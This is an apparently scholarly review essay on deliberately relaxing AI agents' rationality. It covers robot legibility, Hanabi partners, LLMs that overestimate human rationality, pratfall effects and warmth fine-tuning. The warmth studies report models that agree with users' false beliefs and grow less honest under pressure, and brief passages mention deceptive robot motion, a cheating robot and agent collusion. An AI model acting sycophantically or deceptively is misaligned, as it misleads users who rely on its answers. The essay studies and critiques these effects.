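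Reputation sustained much less cooperation than is possible in theory. The models cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in its last round than with a newcomer that had no record, so a good record brought little reward. Shorter records did help here, and adding information about a partner's earlier partners hurt. Reputation also depends on how agents judge one another, for instance whether they blame someone for refusing to help a cheat. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2026) had 21 models judge more than 40,000 fictitious decisions, then modelled how cooperation would fare in populations that followed the models' norms.

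Contracts had the best results, but the conditions were favourable because the experimenters enforced every payment and the players could transfer points freely. Tewolde and colleagues ran each combination of models only three times, so the averages are more reliable than the result for any single pairing. Some agents may also find the rules too complicated. In the stag hunt, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B did not reliably reach the better equilibrium even when they could use contracts, although that equilibrium exists without them.

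Tewolde and colleagues warn that a mechanism can also help agents collude, gaining at the expense of people outside the game. A binding price-fixing deal between the vending agents would have been an example.

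## Predictability and its cost

Two vending agents can fix prices only if each can predict what the other will charge. The company that runs them would also like to predict what both will do, so that it can intervene. A designer who wants a predictable agent therefore has to decide who should be able to predict it. A partner needs to predict the agent to coordinate with it, and the designer needs to because they are responsible for what it does, but an opponent also gains by predicting it.

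### Partner, designer and opponent

Suppose the hospital robot can reach a ward by the main or the side corridor, and its only goal is a fast delivery. The main corridor is faster nine times out of ten, and the slower corridor always takes 10 minutes longer. The robot's sensors show which is faster at the moment. A porter with a wide trolley wants to avoid the robot, and a thief wants to intercept it. Both know the odds, but only the designer can see the sensor readings. The table shows how often each of the three correctly guesses the robot's route.

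| Robot's rule | Porter | Thief | Designer | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the faster corridor (rational baseline) | 90% | 90% | 100% | 0 min |
| Always take the main corridor | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1 min |
| Toss a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 5 min |
| Follow a random timetable that only the porter and designer have | 100% | 50% | 100% | 5 min |

The fixed convention helps the porter and the thief equally to predict the robot, and the coin makes prediction harder for both. The private timetable, while secret, makes the robot more predictable to the porter and less so to the thief. The designer could predict even the coin tosses by storing the starting number of the robot's random number generator, because the same number always produces the same sequence.

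If the porter can always forecast the robot's route, the robot can't be responding to anything the porter doesn't know, so it loses the benefit of using that information. Always taking the main corridor adds only a minute on average because the sensors seldom favour the side corridor. If each corridor were faster half the time, the same convention would add five minutes.

### Predictable, legible and explicable

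A partner may want to know both what a robot is trying to do and which way it will move. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) showed that these two aims can conflict. They call motion predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and legible if it reveals the goal to an observer who doesn't know it. In *Integrating Human Observer Inferences into Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) describe these as opposite inferences, from goal to motion and from motion to goal. In their models, the observer assumes that the robot moves efficiently.

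Suppose the hospital robot is crossing a hall towards one of two doors in the far wall. The table gives illustrative probabilities that an observer might assign to two ways the robot could set out. The last column follows from Bayes' rule if the observer considers both doors equally likely before the robot moves.

| How the robot sets out | Probability if it wants the right door | Probability if it wants the left door | Chance that it wants the right door |
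|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | 60% | 50% | 55% |
| Along the right-hand wall | 10% | 1% | 91% |

If the robot is going to the right-hand door, setting out straight ahead is more predictable, but following the wall is more legible. Robohub's *planning robot motions that humans can relate to* shows the same effect in a robot arm that exaggerates its reach to the right so that people can see sooner which object it is reaching for. In user studies for *Generating Legible Motion* (2013), Dragan and Srinivasa found that moderate departures from the expected path made the robot's intent clearer, but larger ones made people less sure of it.

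Choosing the longer path along the wall relaxes the robot's rationality only if the designer measures the robot by its own travel time. If the goal is for the robot and a person to finish a job quickly together, the longer path may be the best one. In *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan (2015) reports that predictable and legible motion improved performance on a physical task that people and a robot shared. Dragan also extended the method to deception, where the robot moves so that an observer infers the wrong goal. With the thief watching, the robot might start along the left-hand wall.

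Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015), in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, moved from single motions to whole plans. They call a plan explicable to the extent that an observer can link its actions to recognisable tasks, and predictable to the extent that the observer can foresee the next task. In their example, a rover has to put a resource into a storage area and observe two locations. It drives to a resource and loads it, as the observer expected. The observer then expects it to go to the nearby storage area, but it drives off in another direction, perhaps to observe something. When it immediately drives back, the observer can't link the move to any task. Three of these four actions are explicable, although the observer failed to foresee the third.

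Researchers use terms such as "legibility" and "predictability" inconsistently. Zhang and colleagues point out that what Dragan's group calls legibility is similar to what they call predictability. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book on planning, defines behaviour as explicable if it fits any of the plans the person expects, and as predictable if its first steps leave few ways for it to continue. A nurse who thinks either corridor is a sensible route for the robot will find both choices explicable, but she still can't tell which one it will take.

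### Paying for an expected plan

The cheapest plan can be one that no person would expect. Zhang and colleagues imagine a robot that has to darken a bright room. It could adjust the blinds, switch off the lights or break the bulbs, and if it has trouble moving around, breaking the bulbs might cost it the least. Their remedy is to choose the plan π that minimises

cost(π) + α × distance(π, π_H)

where π_H is the plan that the person expects and α sets how much the difference matters. With α at zero, the robot follows its rational baseline. The formula resembles the anchored rule for choosing routes, but the reference pattern here is what people expect from the robot, which may differ from what they do themselves. A porter might take the stairs and still expect the robot to use the lift.

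Suppose a nurse sends the robot to a ward and expects it to use the main corridor. The robot knows that the hospital kitchen is empty at this hour and that going through it is shorter. For simplicity, a route's distance from the expected one is the number of turns on it that the nurse would not expect.

| Route | Minutes | Unexpected turns | Total at α = 0 | Total at α = 1 | Total at α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
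| Kitchen | 6 | 4 | **6** | 10 | 18 |
| Side corridor | 7 | 1 | 7 | **8** | 10 |
| Main corridor | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 | **9** |

Here α is the number of minutes the designer will add to a trip to avoid one surprising turn. The robot goes through the kitchen if α is below one third, takes the side corridor if α is between one third and two, and takes the main corridor if α is above two. The main corridor avoids every surprising turn but adds three minutes per trip, while the side corridor avoids most of them and adds one.

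The robot can't look up what the nurse expects, so Zhang and colleagues have people watch example plans and label each action with the task it seems to serve. A program learns from these labels to estimate how people would interpret a new plan. If visitors supply the labels, though, the robot may avoid the kitchen even when it is working with a night nurse who uses the short cut herself. It may also stay on a slow route just because nobody has told the nurse that it is slow.

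The light bulb example is weaker support for explicable planning than it first appears, because the main problem is that the robot's cost function leaves out the price of new bulbs. A penalty for surprising people may make up for such omissions, since few people expect a robot to break things. But it also discourages harmless methods that people don't expect.

### Rule-based and learned partners

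Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which each player sees the partner's cards but not their own. The players build five piles in ascending order for a maximum of 25 points. They communicate mainly through a limited number of hints, each of which identifies all the partner's cards of one colour or number. Players therefore have to work out why their partner gave a particular hint or discarded a particular card.

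Programs that learn by playing with copies of themselves often develop private conventions. *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) includes a table of earlier results in which one learned program averages 24.0 points with itself and 21.1 with programs it had not trained with, but only 9.2 with people. The test conditions varied, but the difference is large.

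Siu and colleagues had 29 people play three games with each of two agents, without telling them which was which. SmartBot follows hand-written rules, while Other-Play is a learned agent designed to work well with unfamiliar partners. Scores did not differ significantly between the two, but participants preferred SmartBot on every direct comparison except mental workload. They trusted it more, understood it better and even thought it was the better player. One participant scored a total of 70 points with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot, but still gave SmartBot the strongest possible preference.

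Experienced players rated Other-Play much lower than novices did, while the two groups rated SmartBot about equally. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, which is difficult with a partner whose moves they can't interpret. Even the designers of such an agent may not foresee what it will do. Other-Play's training method was meant to prevent private conventions, yet some versions used colour hints to signal a discard of the fifth card.

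The experiment shows that people can prefer a partner that does not earn them more points. It can't show the effect of relaxing an agent's rationality, because SmartBot is a different program and not a relaxed version of Other-Play. It also had only 29 participants, and scores varied widely, so it could have missed a real difference in performance.

A larger experiment has since contradicted the idea that people generally prefer rule-based partners. In *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) tested eight agents with 241 people. Each person played four games with one agent and four with another. Some of the highest teamwork ratings went to learned agents trained by off-belief learning. The simplest of these acts only on what the cards and hints reveal under the rules, without relying on conventions. Higher versions choose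 moves as if their partner played like the version below, much as a level-*k* player does.

In the later study, SmartBot and Other-Play received similar ratings. Siu and colleagues present this as support for their earlier result, although the earlier participants had clearly preferred SmartBot. The change may reflect who took part, since most of the first group considered themselves experienced, and its novices had also rated the two agents about equally.

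The 2025 experiment confirmed that a team's score is a poor guide to how people rate their partner. Excluding the agent that played at random, the correlation between score and rating was only 0.20, and the strongest correlation between any measure of an agent's behaviour and its ratings was 0.33. Other-Play and another learned agent had the best scores with unfamiliar programs, but people gave both low ratings.

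People reacted badly to moves that looked like obvious mistakes, such as discarding a card that the agent's information showed to be playable. Siu and colleagues estimate that every additional percentage point of such discards lowers an agent's rating by 9 points out of 35. But apart from the random agent, no agent made this mistake in more than about half a per cent of its moves when playing with other programs, so the estimate goes beyond the data. The agents also differed in many other ways, so the correlation does not show that the discards caused the low ratings.

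People gave somewhat higher ratings to agents that used a wider variety of actions, so being predictable to a partner is different from being repetitive. An agent that discarded a card every turn would be predictable but almost useless. Siu and colleagues expect that people would prefer more repetition in other work, such as manufacturing.

Neither experiment included human partners for comparison. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) describes a Hanabi study in which 94 people each played with another person, with a rule-based agent derived from human play, and with a learned agent that had trained with the rule-based one. The researchers used this and two other studies to develop questionnaires about cooperation. A design with both human and artificial partners can show whether people judge a program more harshly than they judge a person who is equally hard to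 understand.

### Agents anchored to human play

In Diplomacy, another player may be a partner on one turn and an opponent on the next. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Bakhtin and colleagues used no human games to train an agent for the version in which players cannot talk. They found that its strategy was incompatible with those of agents that had learned from human play, much as private conventions in Hanabi fail with players who don't know them.

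Their later agents stay close to human habits unless another move is clearly better. In a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants, two versions of these agents ranked first and third. Both had a higher average score than every person who played more than two games.

The anchor could have helped in two ways. It may have made the agents' moves familiar enough for others to cooperate with them, and it gave the agents a better model of what people would do. The second advantage does not require relaxing rationality, because a maximiser also benefits from better forecasts. The tournament ranked players by score, so it cannot separate the two explanations or show whether people found the agents easier to predict.

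*Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) applies a related approach to Hanabi. It uses models of human decisions in training because having people play millions of games with a program is impractical.

### Explaining instead of conforming

A robot that can talk may not need to take a slower route. In the kitchen example, avoiding every surprise adds three minutes to each trip. If the robot takes one minute to tell the nurse that the kitchen is empty at this hour, she will expect the short cut from then on. The fastest route is then also the explicable one, and the first trip alone saves more time than the explanation took.

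Restricting an agent to moves that people expect can also exclude its best moves. Siu and colleagues give the example of a move that the program AlphaGo made against Lee Sedol in a game of Go, which looked like a mistake but later turned out to be decisive. They suggest either training cooperative agents to avoid moves that look irrational or explaining such moves to the partner beforehand. Zhang and colleagues also think that a robot should explain itself if it can't find a plan that is both efficient and explicable.

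An explanation helps only if the other person hears, understands and believes it before they have to react. A pedestrian deciding whether to step in front of a car may have a second or two, and Hanabi players can't explain their moves because the rules forbid it. Each stranger also needs a separate explanation. If the robot passes 30 visitors and each spends 10 seconds listening, the explanations take five minutes of their time to save the robot three. A published cognitive theory could provide the explanation in advance, but few visitors would look it up. Announcing the route would also tell the thief where the robot is going.

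Explanation therefore works best with regular partners who have time to listen, while expected behaviour is more useful in brief or silent encounters.

### Overestimating people's rationality

An agent needs an accurate idea of how people think to avoid surprising them or to know when to explain itself. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi warn designers against assuming that people are perfectly rational, but many methods for modelling another agent need some prior knowledge of it. Language models have learned from a vast amount of human writing, so they might seem well suited to modelling people.

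*Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 9,831 choices between gambles. In one example, a person can take $5 for certain or a 50 per cent chance of $10. The researchers asked five models to predict what people would choose, then compared the predictions and people's actual choices with each other and with the option that had the higher expected value. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with expected value and 0.61 with the actual choices. The actual choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with expected value. GPT-4o's answers came closer to what people had done when the researchers asked it to predict what monkeys would choose.

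Part of the difference could come from asking the model to name one option. If 60 per cent of people choose the better gamble, the model should always name that gamble, and so will look more rational than the group. But the models gave similar results, with slightly lower correlations, when Liu and colleagues asked what share of people would choose each option. Reasoning step by step also brought GPT-4o's predictions closer to people's choices than answering immediately did, so designers can't solve the problem just by switching reasoning off.

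A robot could make the same mistake with the porter. Suppose the corridor always takes five minutes, while the lift takes one minute 60 per cent of the time and ten minutes otherwise. The lift is faster on average, at 4.6 minutes. A robot that assumes the porter will minimise average time expects the porter to take the lift, so it takes the corridor to keep out of the way. If the porter prefers to be sure of arriving in five minutes, the two meet in the corridor.

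People also assume that others are more rational than they are. In an earlier psychology experiment, participants saw another person's choices and inferred that person's preferences. Liu and colleagues gave the models the same task, and GPT-4o's answers correlated with the participants' at 0.97. A model's explanation of someone's behaviour may therefore sound right to other people even when its forecasts are wrong.

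*Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) later found a similar error in the beauty contest, a game in which players choose numbers and try to come closest to a fraction of the average. If the fraction is two thirds and the others average 36, the winning number is 24. A player who expects everyone to reason further may choose 5 and lose. According to The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds*, the researchers tested models including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 and concluded that the models expected people to be more rational and strategically sophisticated than people are. A low number is indirect evidence of this, though, because the model may be repeating the textbook solution of zero.

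Newer models may not correct the error. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reports that models play closer to the Nash equilibrium than people do in beauty contests, and that differences between human and model play persist across model generations. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), the newer model followed expected value more closely in six of seven model families. The older models could also calculate expected value, but they gave more weight to the details of the scenario. These were the models' own choices, so they don't show what a model would predict about a person. But an agent that uses its own choices to predict people's choices would now misjudge them more often.

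More information about a person may make predictions more accurate. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (Pilli and Nallur, 2026) gave models people's demographic details and earlier dialogue and asked them to predict each person's decisions. The predictions reproduced people's common tendencies to choose differently when options were worded differently and to stay with an existing option. They also reproduced how these biases grew stronger under a heavier mental load. Here too, the newer model was not better, as GPT-5 did worse than models from the GPT-4 family.

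People can also misjudge the agent. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) found that participants in a beauty contest game played for money chose lower numbers against language models than against other people. More of them chose zero, mainly those good at strategic reasoning. Participants who chose zero explained that they expected the models to reason well and, more surprisingly, to cooperate. If a designer relaxes an agent's rationality without telling its partners, the best strategists among them may predict its behavior least accurately.

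## Social acceptability and the risks of human-like imperfection

People who expect a machine to reason flawlessly can misjudge what it will do, and they may also find the machine hard to like. Psychologists have reported since the 1960s that a clumsy mistake can make a very competent person more attractive, and they call this the pratfall effect. If people respond to machines in the same way, a designer could increase an agent's acceptability by making it slightly worse at its job.

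### Liking, trust, use and reliance

Whether this works depends on which part of acceptability the designer has in mind. People may like an agent (enjoy its company), trust it (believe it will do what it is supposed to do), keep using it when they have a choice, or rely on it by acting on its advice or leaving work to it. A company that sells the agent usually benefits from increases in all four, but relying on the agent benefits the user only where it does better than the user would alone.

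Suppose a chatbot answers 95 per cent of questions about train times correctly but only 60 per cent of questions about drug interactions, while a user who looks up the answers gets 80 per cent right on both topics. The user should ask the chatbot about train times and look up drug interactions. If a friendlier manner persuades the user to ask the chatbot about everything, the user likes, trusts and uses it more, but gets wrong answers about drug interactions twice as often.

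### Robots that make mistakes

In *To err is robot*, Mirnig, Stollnberger and colleagues (2017) looked for the pratfall effect with NAO, a small humanoid robot. Each of 45 participants spent about 12 minutes answering ten questions from the robot and then following its instructions for ten tasks with Lego bricks. A hidden researcher controlled the robot, which made no mistakes with 24 participants and eight with each of the other 21. Four of the mistakes broke social norms, such as interrupting the participant or telling them to throw three bricks on the floor. The other four were technical failures, such as repeating a word as if stuck or failing to grasp an object.

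On a five-point scale, participants rated the faulty robot 4.30 for likeability and the flawless one 3.93. The two robots' intelligence ratings hardly differed (3.33 and 3.23). Participants rated the faulty robot less human-like (1.97 compared with 2.33), but this difference was not statistically significant.

The result for liking is fragile, because its *p*-value was 0.044 and a strict correction for testing three scales would lower the threshold to about 0.017. The ratings also don't support the usual explanation of the pratfall effect, which is that a mistake makes someone seem more human. Many participants laughed at the mistakes, so they may have liked the faulty robot more because it was entertaining. The mistakes had no consequences for them, and most were students who had never dealt with a robot before. Their amusement might have faded over several weeks of use.

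Mistakes in the task itself have had less favorable effects. Mirnig and colleagues describe an experiment by Marco Ragni and colleagues (2016) in which people competed against a robot in reasoning and memory tasks. When the robot made errors, participants enjoyed the contest more, but they thought the robot was less competent and reliable, and they performed worse themselves.

In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015) studied both what people thought of a home companion robot and whether they did as it asked. The robot behaved either correctly or faultily, then made several unusual requests. Participants considered the faulty robot less trustworthy and less reliable, but this made little difference to whether they complied. The kind of request mattered more, including whether they could undo its effects. Paul Robinette and colleagues (2014) found a similar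 pattern in a simulated emergency, where people thought worse of a guide robot after its first error but were no less likely to follow it the next time.

| Experiment | Liking or enjoyment | Trust or perceived competence | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirnig and colleagues | Higher with errors | No clear difference in perceived intelligence | Laughed and looked up at the robot |
| Ragni and colleagues | Higher with errors | Lower | Performed worse |
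| Salem and colleagues | – | Lower | Complied about as often |
| Robinette and colleagues | – | Lower opinion of the robot | Followed it about as often |

The last two rows are the most worrying for designers who hope visible mistakes will teach people caution. People noticed that the robot was unreliable but went along with it anyway. Judged by a trust questionnaire, they would have seemed to have adjusted to its real ability, even though their behaviour had hardly changed.

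Of these findings, the loss of trust has the most support. A meta-analysis by Peter Hancock and colleagues (2011) also found that a robot's performance was more strongly associated with trust than its other characteristics were. The gain in liking depends more on the circumstances. In online surveys by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues (2010) and Daniel Brooks and colleagues (2016), people rated a robot worse when its failure affected the person it was serving. In the 2025 Hanabi experiment, agents that made obvious mistakes in a shared task also received lower ratings. A harmless mistake may make people like a robot they meet once, but there is little reason to expect the same effect when a partner's mistakes lose them points.

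### Breaking a norm and admitting a fault

A robot can make social errors, such as interrupting someone, independently of technical errors, such as dropping a cup. Mirnig and colleagues can't tell which kind people liked, because everyone who met their faulty robot experienced both. People may also classify the same kind of act differently. Elaine Short and colleagues (2010) had a robot cheat at rock-paper-scissors. When it announced a different hand from the one it had shown, players thought it was malfunctioning. When it changed its hand after seeing theirs, they thought it was cheating on purpose. Players engaged more with the cheating robot than with a fair one, but they might not have been willing to play it for money.

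Unlike making a deliberate mistake, admitting a mistake adds no error. In *Vulnerable Robots Positively Shape Human Conversational Dynamics in a Human-Robot Team* (Traeger, Strohkorb Sebo et al., 2020), 51 groups of three people each played 30 rounds of a collaborative game with a robot. Depending on the group, the robot ended each round by making a vulnerable statement (such as admitting a mistake), making a neutral statement or staying silent. People in groups with the vulnerable robot talked substantially more to one another, shared the conversation somewhat more equally and thought better of their group.

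The experiment found a benefit to relations between the people, but it does not show that anyone trusted the robot more or used its help more wisely. It does suggest that designers can make use of imperfection without relaxing the agent's rationality, because every real robot already makes mistakes that it can acknowledge.

A robot's response to its own mistake can also affect how much people like it differently from how willing they are to use it again. In Lee and colleagues' survey, people liked a service robot more and thought it more competent if it apologised. Offering compensation such as a refund made them more satisfied with the service, but they remained hesitant to use the robot again.

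### Training language models to be warm

Language models can seem human-like through their tone alone, and many developers train them to sound friendly. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested the effects of such training in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They took 1,617 conversations between people and ChatGPT and instructed GPT-4o to rewrite the 3,667 answers with more empathy, reassurance and informal language, without changing the facts. They then fine-tuned five existing models, training them further on the rewritten answers. The models ranged from the small Llama-8B to GPT-4o.

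Ibrahim and colleagues tested each model before and after warmth training on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical knowledge. The original models got 4 to 35 per cent of the questions wrong, depending on the test. After training, error rates rose by an average of 4.9 percentage points on trivia and 8.6 on medical knowledge, with the other two tests in between. The abstract's figure of a 10 to 30 point rise is larger than the average for any of the four tests, so it describes the worse cases.

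The gap changed when the researchers added a personal remark to the question:

| What the user added | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| How much was at stake | 7.4 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A mistaken belief about the answer | 11.0 |
| A mistaken belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Agreeing with a user's mistaken belief is called sycophancy. An Oxford Internet Institute page (2026) gives a milder example. When asked whether coughing can stop a heart attack, most models answer that this is a hoax, which is what a user in a crisis needs to hear, but a warm model might call it "an interesting response".

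Ibrahim and colleagues tried to rule out other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for Llama-8B, which lost 8.6 points on one test. They refused harmful requests about as often. They also gave shorter answers, but adjusting for length reduced the average gap only from 7.43 to 6.99 points. Putting the warmth instructions in a prompt, without training, had similar but weaker and less consistent effects.

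The most important control was cold training, in which the researchers fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations in a direct, neutral style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. If fine-tuning itself had caused the losses in accuracy, the cold models should have become less accurate too.

### Warmth or the training data

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that such losses may come from the training conversations rather than the warmth. To separate the two possible causes, they trained models on the original answers, with no change of tone. Cold training could not fully separate them, because it also changes the style, and a more direct style could offset damage done by the conversations. Shi and colleagues used 15,870 conversations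 from the same kind of collection and three models with about 8 billion parameters each.

The table shows the changes averaged across the three models. "Adaptive" answers varied in tone with the subject, such as direct for a question about mathematics and warm for one about distress.

| Test | Original answers | Warm answers | Adaptive answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | −7.0 points | −6.7 | −8.0 |
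| Common misconceptions | −7.0 | −5.7 | −5.0 |
| Medical knowledge | −5.0 | −5.3 | −4.3 |

On these tests, the models lost about as much accuracy without added warmth. Shi and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between rambling conversations and short factual questions. When they trained on 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions, most of the losses shrank.

Differences in model size and test design may explain why the two studies seem to conflict. Ibrahim and colleagues ran the cold control on larger models, and had already noticed that a small one lost general ability. Much of the damage in small models may come from fine-tuning itself, with warmth contributing more in large ones. Ibrahim and colleagues also let the models answer freely, whereas Shi and colleagues used multiple choice for misconceptions and medicine, which leaves less room to soften an answer. Shi and colleagues'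 models already agreed with users on more than 90 per cent of the sycophancy questions before any training, so the test could hardly have detected a rise.

Some of Shi and colleagues' own results count against warmth. They measured honesty by whether a model under pressure contradicted the beliefs it stated without pressure. After training on the better-matched examples in a uniformly warm tone, honesty fell in all three models, by 23, 9 and 13 points. With an adaptive tone, it fell by 8, rose by 20 and fell by 6, respectively. The questions were the same, so the tone of the answers apparently mattered. In a preliminary experiment, one model rewarded directly for empathy became more empathetic but recalled fewer facts and was less honest.

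Adding sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to factual questions increased honesty in all six model versions tested but worsened medical reasoning in five. The original Llama model's accuracy on medical reasoning fell from 43 to 29 per cent, partly because it sometimes referred people to crisis support instead of answering.

Other training methods may produce warmth without its drawbacks. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a method that made four models warmer and safer, though general knowledge declined slightly. Its exploratory analysis suggests that warmth and compliance with users can become less closely linked inside a model. The size of the drawbacks remains uncertain for today's largest models, whose developers use more elaborate training than either group did.

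### A relaxation or a second goal

A warm model that gives more wrong answers is a poor fit for the definition of an agent with relaxed rationality, even though it resembles one. The definition requires a specified departure from rationality, but Ibrahim and colleagues specified only a warm tone and asked for the facts to stay the same, so the errors were a side effect.

Kochanowicz, Tan and Thalmann (2016), in *Modeling human-like non-rationality for social agents*, call a decision irrational if it falls short of the best action for the agent's goal, and non-rational if the agent reached it without explicit reasoning, whatever the result. On their account, a goal can't be irrational. A model that agrees that the Earth is flat has failed if it aims only at accuracy, but it may have done what its training rewarded if it also aims to please. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi note that people often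 judge language models by standards that differ from the models' training goals.

It is therefore more accurate to describe warmth as a second goal that competes with accuracy. Suppose a model gives each possible reply the value

accuracy + *w* × warmth

where *w* is the weight on warmth. A user who feels low has said that the Earth is flat. The numbers are illustrative:

| Reply | Accuracy | Warmth |
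|---|---|---|
| Correct the user bluntly | 1 | 0 |
| Correct the user kindly | 1 | 0.7 |
| Agree | 0 | 1 |

Agreeing has the highest value only if *w* exceeds 3.3. If the model has never learned to disagree kindly and its best attempt scores 0.2 for warmth, it agrees once *w* exceeds 1.25. A model can become less accurate because warmth is given more weight, or because it lacks a good way to be warm and right at once. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest addressing the first cause by rewarding warmth and accuracy together, and the second by training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the responses of skilled therapists.

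A designer could still build a real relaxation into a chatbot, such as a rule against correcting a grieving person's harmless mistakes about the past. Accuracy would remain the goal, and the designer could count how often the rule applied and switch it off. Warmth that training has spread through the whole model is much harder to isolate. The original model is available for comparison, but it may differ from the warm one in other ways, which is the point in dispute with Shi and colleagues.

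### The objection that staged imperfection deceives

So far, the question has been whether imperfection works. Someone may object to it even if it does:

1. The designer makes an agent err or express feelings because of the effect this has on people.
2. The effect depends on people believing that the agent could not have done better, or that it feels what it expresses.
3. The designer knows that this belief is false, or has no good reason to think it true.
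4. It is wrong to encourage such a belief for one's own benefit without the other person's consent.
5. The people who rely on the agent also bear the cost, in wasted time, wrong answers or misplaced trust.
6. Designers should therefore not stage imperfection or feeling.

The second premise is the easiest to doubt. People laugh at a film without believing that the actor slipped, and they may enjoy a clumsy robot in the same way. In the bargaining experiments, people conceded to an angry agent although they knew it was a computer. But people can know that something is a machine without knowing that its mistakes are deliberate. A participant may feel indulgent towards NAO if they think it can't grasp an object, and then feel rather foolish on learning that the failure was deliberate.

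The third premise applies only to some designs. A robot that apologises for a real failure has not misled anyone about its ability, whereas one that fails on purpose and then apologises misleads people with both the failure and the apology. A relaxed agent falls in between, because it really does make mistakes but could have avoided them. The premise does not rule out that a language model might have feelings. It requires only that the designer has no grounds for the feelings on display, and a developer who trains a model to write "I'm so sorry" usually has none, having taught it only a phrase.

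The fifth premise has the best evidence. Participants in Ragni and colleagues' study enjoyed the faulty robot but did worse at their tasks. The warm models made the most extra errors for users who were sad or already mistaken, and those users may be the least likely to check an answer. On medical questions, the error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points, or 86 more wrong answers per thousand. The company gains from the friendliness whether or not anyone notices these errors. This part of the objection would still apply if nobody were deceived.

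### Disclosure, consent and low stakes

Designers can largely avoid the charge of deception by telling people that a robot makes some mistakes on purpose, but this may also remove the benefit. Mirnig and colleagues explained the purpose of their experiment only after participants had rated the robot, so their result can't show whether people would have liked it as much had they known the mistakes were deliberate.

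The closest evidence concerns a simpler disclosure, that a partner or writer is a machine, and it is mixed. Fatimah Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues (2019) had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a program. The program got more cooperation than human partners did, but only when players did not know it was a program. Yidan Yin and colleagues (2024) found that people felt more heard after receiving a message written by AI than one written by a person, but felt less heard when the message was labeled as coming from AI. Dariya Ovsyannikova and colleagues (2025), however, found that people rated AI responses as more compassionate than human ones even when they knew who had written them. Those raters were judging replies to somebody else, and people who need comfort themselves may care more about whether the compassion is sincere.

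Disclosure also does little to reduce reliance. Participants in Salem and colleagues' study saw for themselves that the robot was faulty, and this mostly changed their opinion of it rather than how much they relied on it. A notice in the settings is unlikely to reduce reliance more than seeing the faults did.

A designer can ask users for consent, for example by letting them choose a warm personality for a chatbot. That respects people who want company more than facts. But someone who chooses a friendly tone has not knowingly accepted worse medical answers unless the company has measured and published the difference in error rates. The consent also covers only the user, so if a parent asks the chatbot about a child's medicine, the child bears a risk without having agreed to it.

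The remaining reply is to allow imperfection only where little can go wrong. This is at least workable for household robots, since participants in *Human Perceptions of the Severity of Domestic Robot Errors* (2017) consistently separated mistakes with limited consequences from those with severe ones. A designer could restrict deliberate errors to the first group, so that a robot might fumble a toy brick, for example, but never a pan of hot oil.

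A chatbot is harder to restrict, because a conversation can move from a film to a chest pain in one sentence. The accuracy gap between Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models and the original models stayed at 7.4 points when users mentioned the stakes. The chatbot would need a reliable way to recognise a serious question and change its manner. Shi and colleagues tried something like this with a prompt that asked for warmth on emotional matters and directness on factual ones. With GPT-4o-mini, it gave the best trivia score of the eight prompts they compared, while a prompt for constant warmth cut accuracy from 73 to 62 per cent. However, the model remained sycophantic under every prompt, agreeing with users at least 89 per cent of the time.

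## Testing a relaxation for lost payoff and exploitation

A designer who makes an agent fall short on purpose has to find out how much this costs and who gains from it. The loss in goal attainment is the gap between what the rational baseline achieves and what the relaxed agent achieves with the same kind of partner:

loss = *J*(baseline, partner) − *J*(relaxed, partner)

*J* is the agent's average utility over a whole run, measured by the goal the designer assigned. A negative loss is a gain. The partner runs the same program with both agents but may respond to them differently.

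### Loss per move and loss per relationship

Suppose the vending agent again buys goods on credit. Each delivery costs the supplier $100. The agent promises to pay $130 for it, then sells the goods for $160. Both sides know there will be exactly ten deals. The relaxed agent always pays, while the rational baseline pays only if doing so earns it more money overall.

| Supplier | Rational baseline earns | Agent that always pays earns | Loss |
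|---|---|---|---|
| Delivers every time, whatever happens | $1,600 | $300 | $1,300 |
| Stops delivering after a missed payment | $430 | $300 | $130 |
| Knows which program the agent runs | $0 | $300 | −$300 |

If the supplier never reacts, the relaxed agent, which always pays, loses $130 on every deal. If the supplier stops after a missed payment, the baseline pays nine times to keep the deliveries coming and cheats on the tenth. A supplier that knows the baseline's program expects no payment for the tenth delivery, so it won't make that delivery. The baseline then has no reason to pay for the ninth, and the same reasoning rules out every earlier deal. The relaxed agent still gets all ten deliveries.

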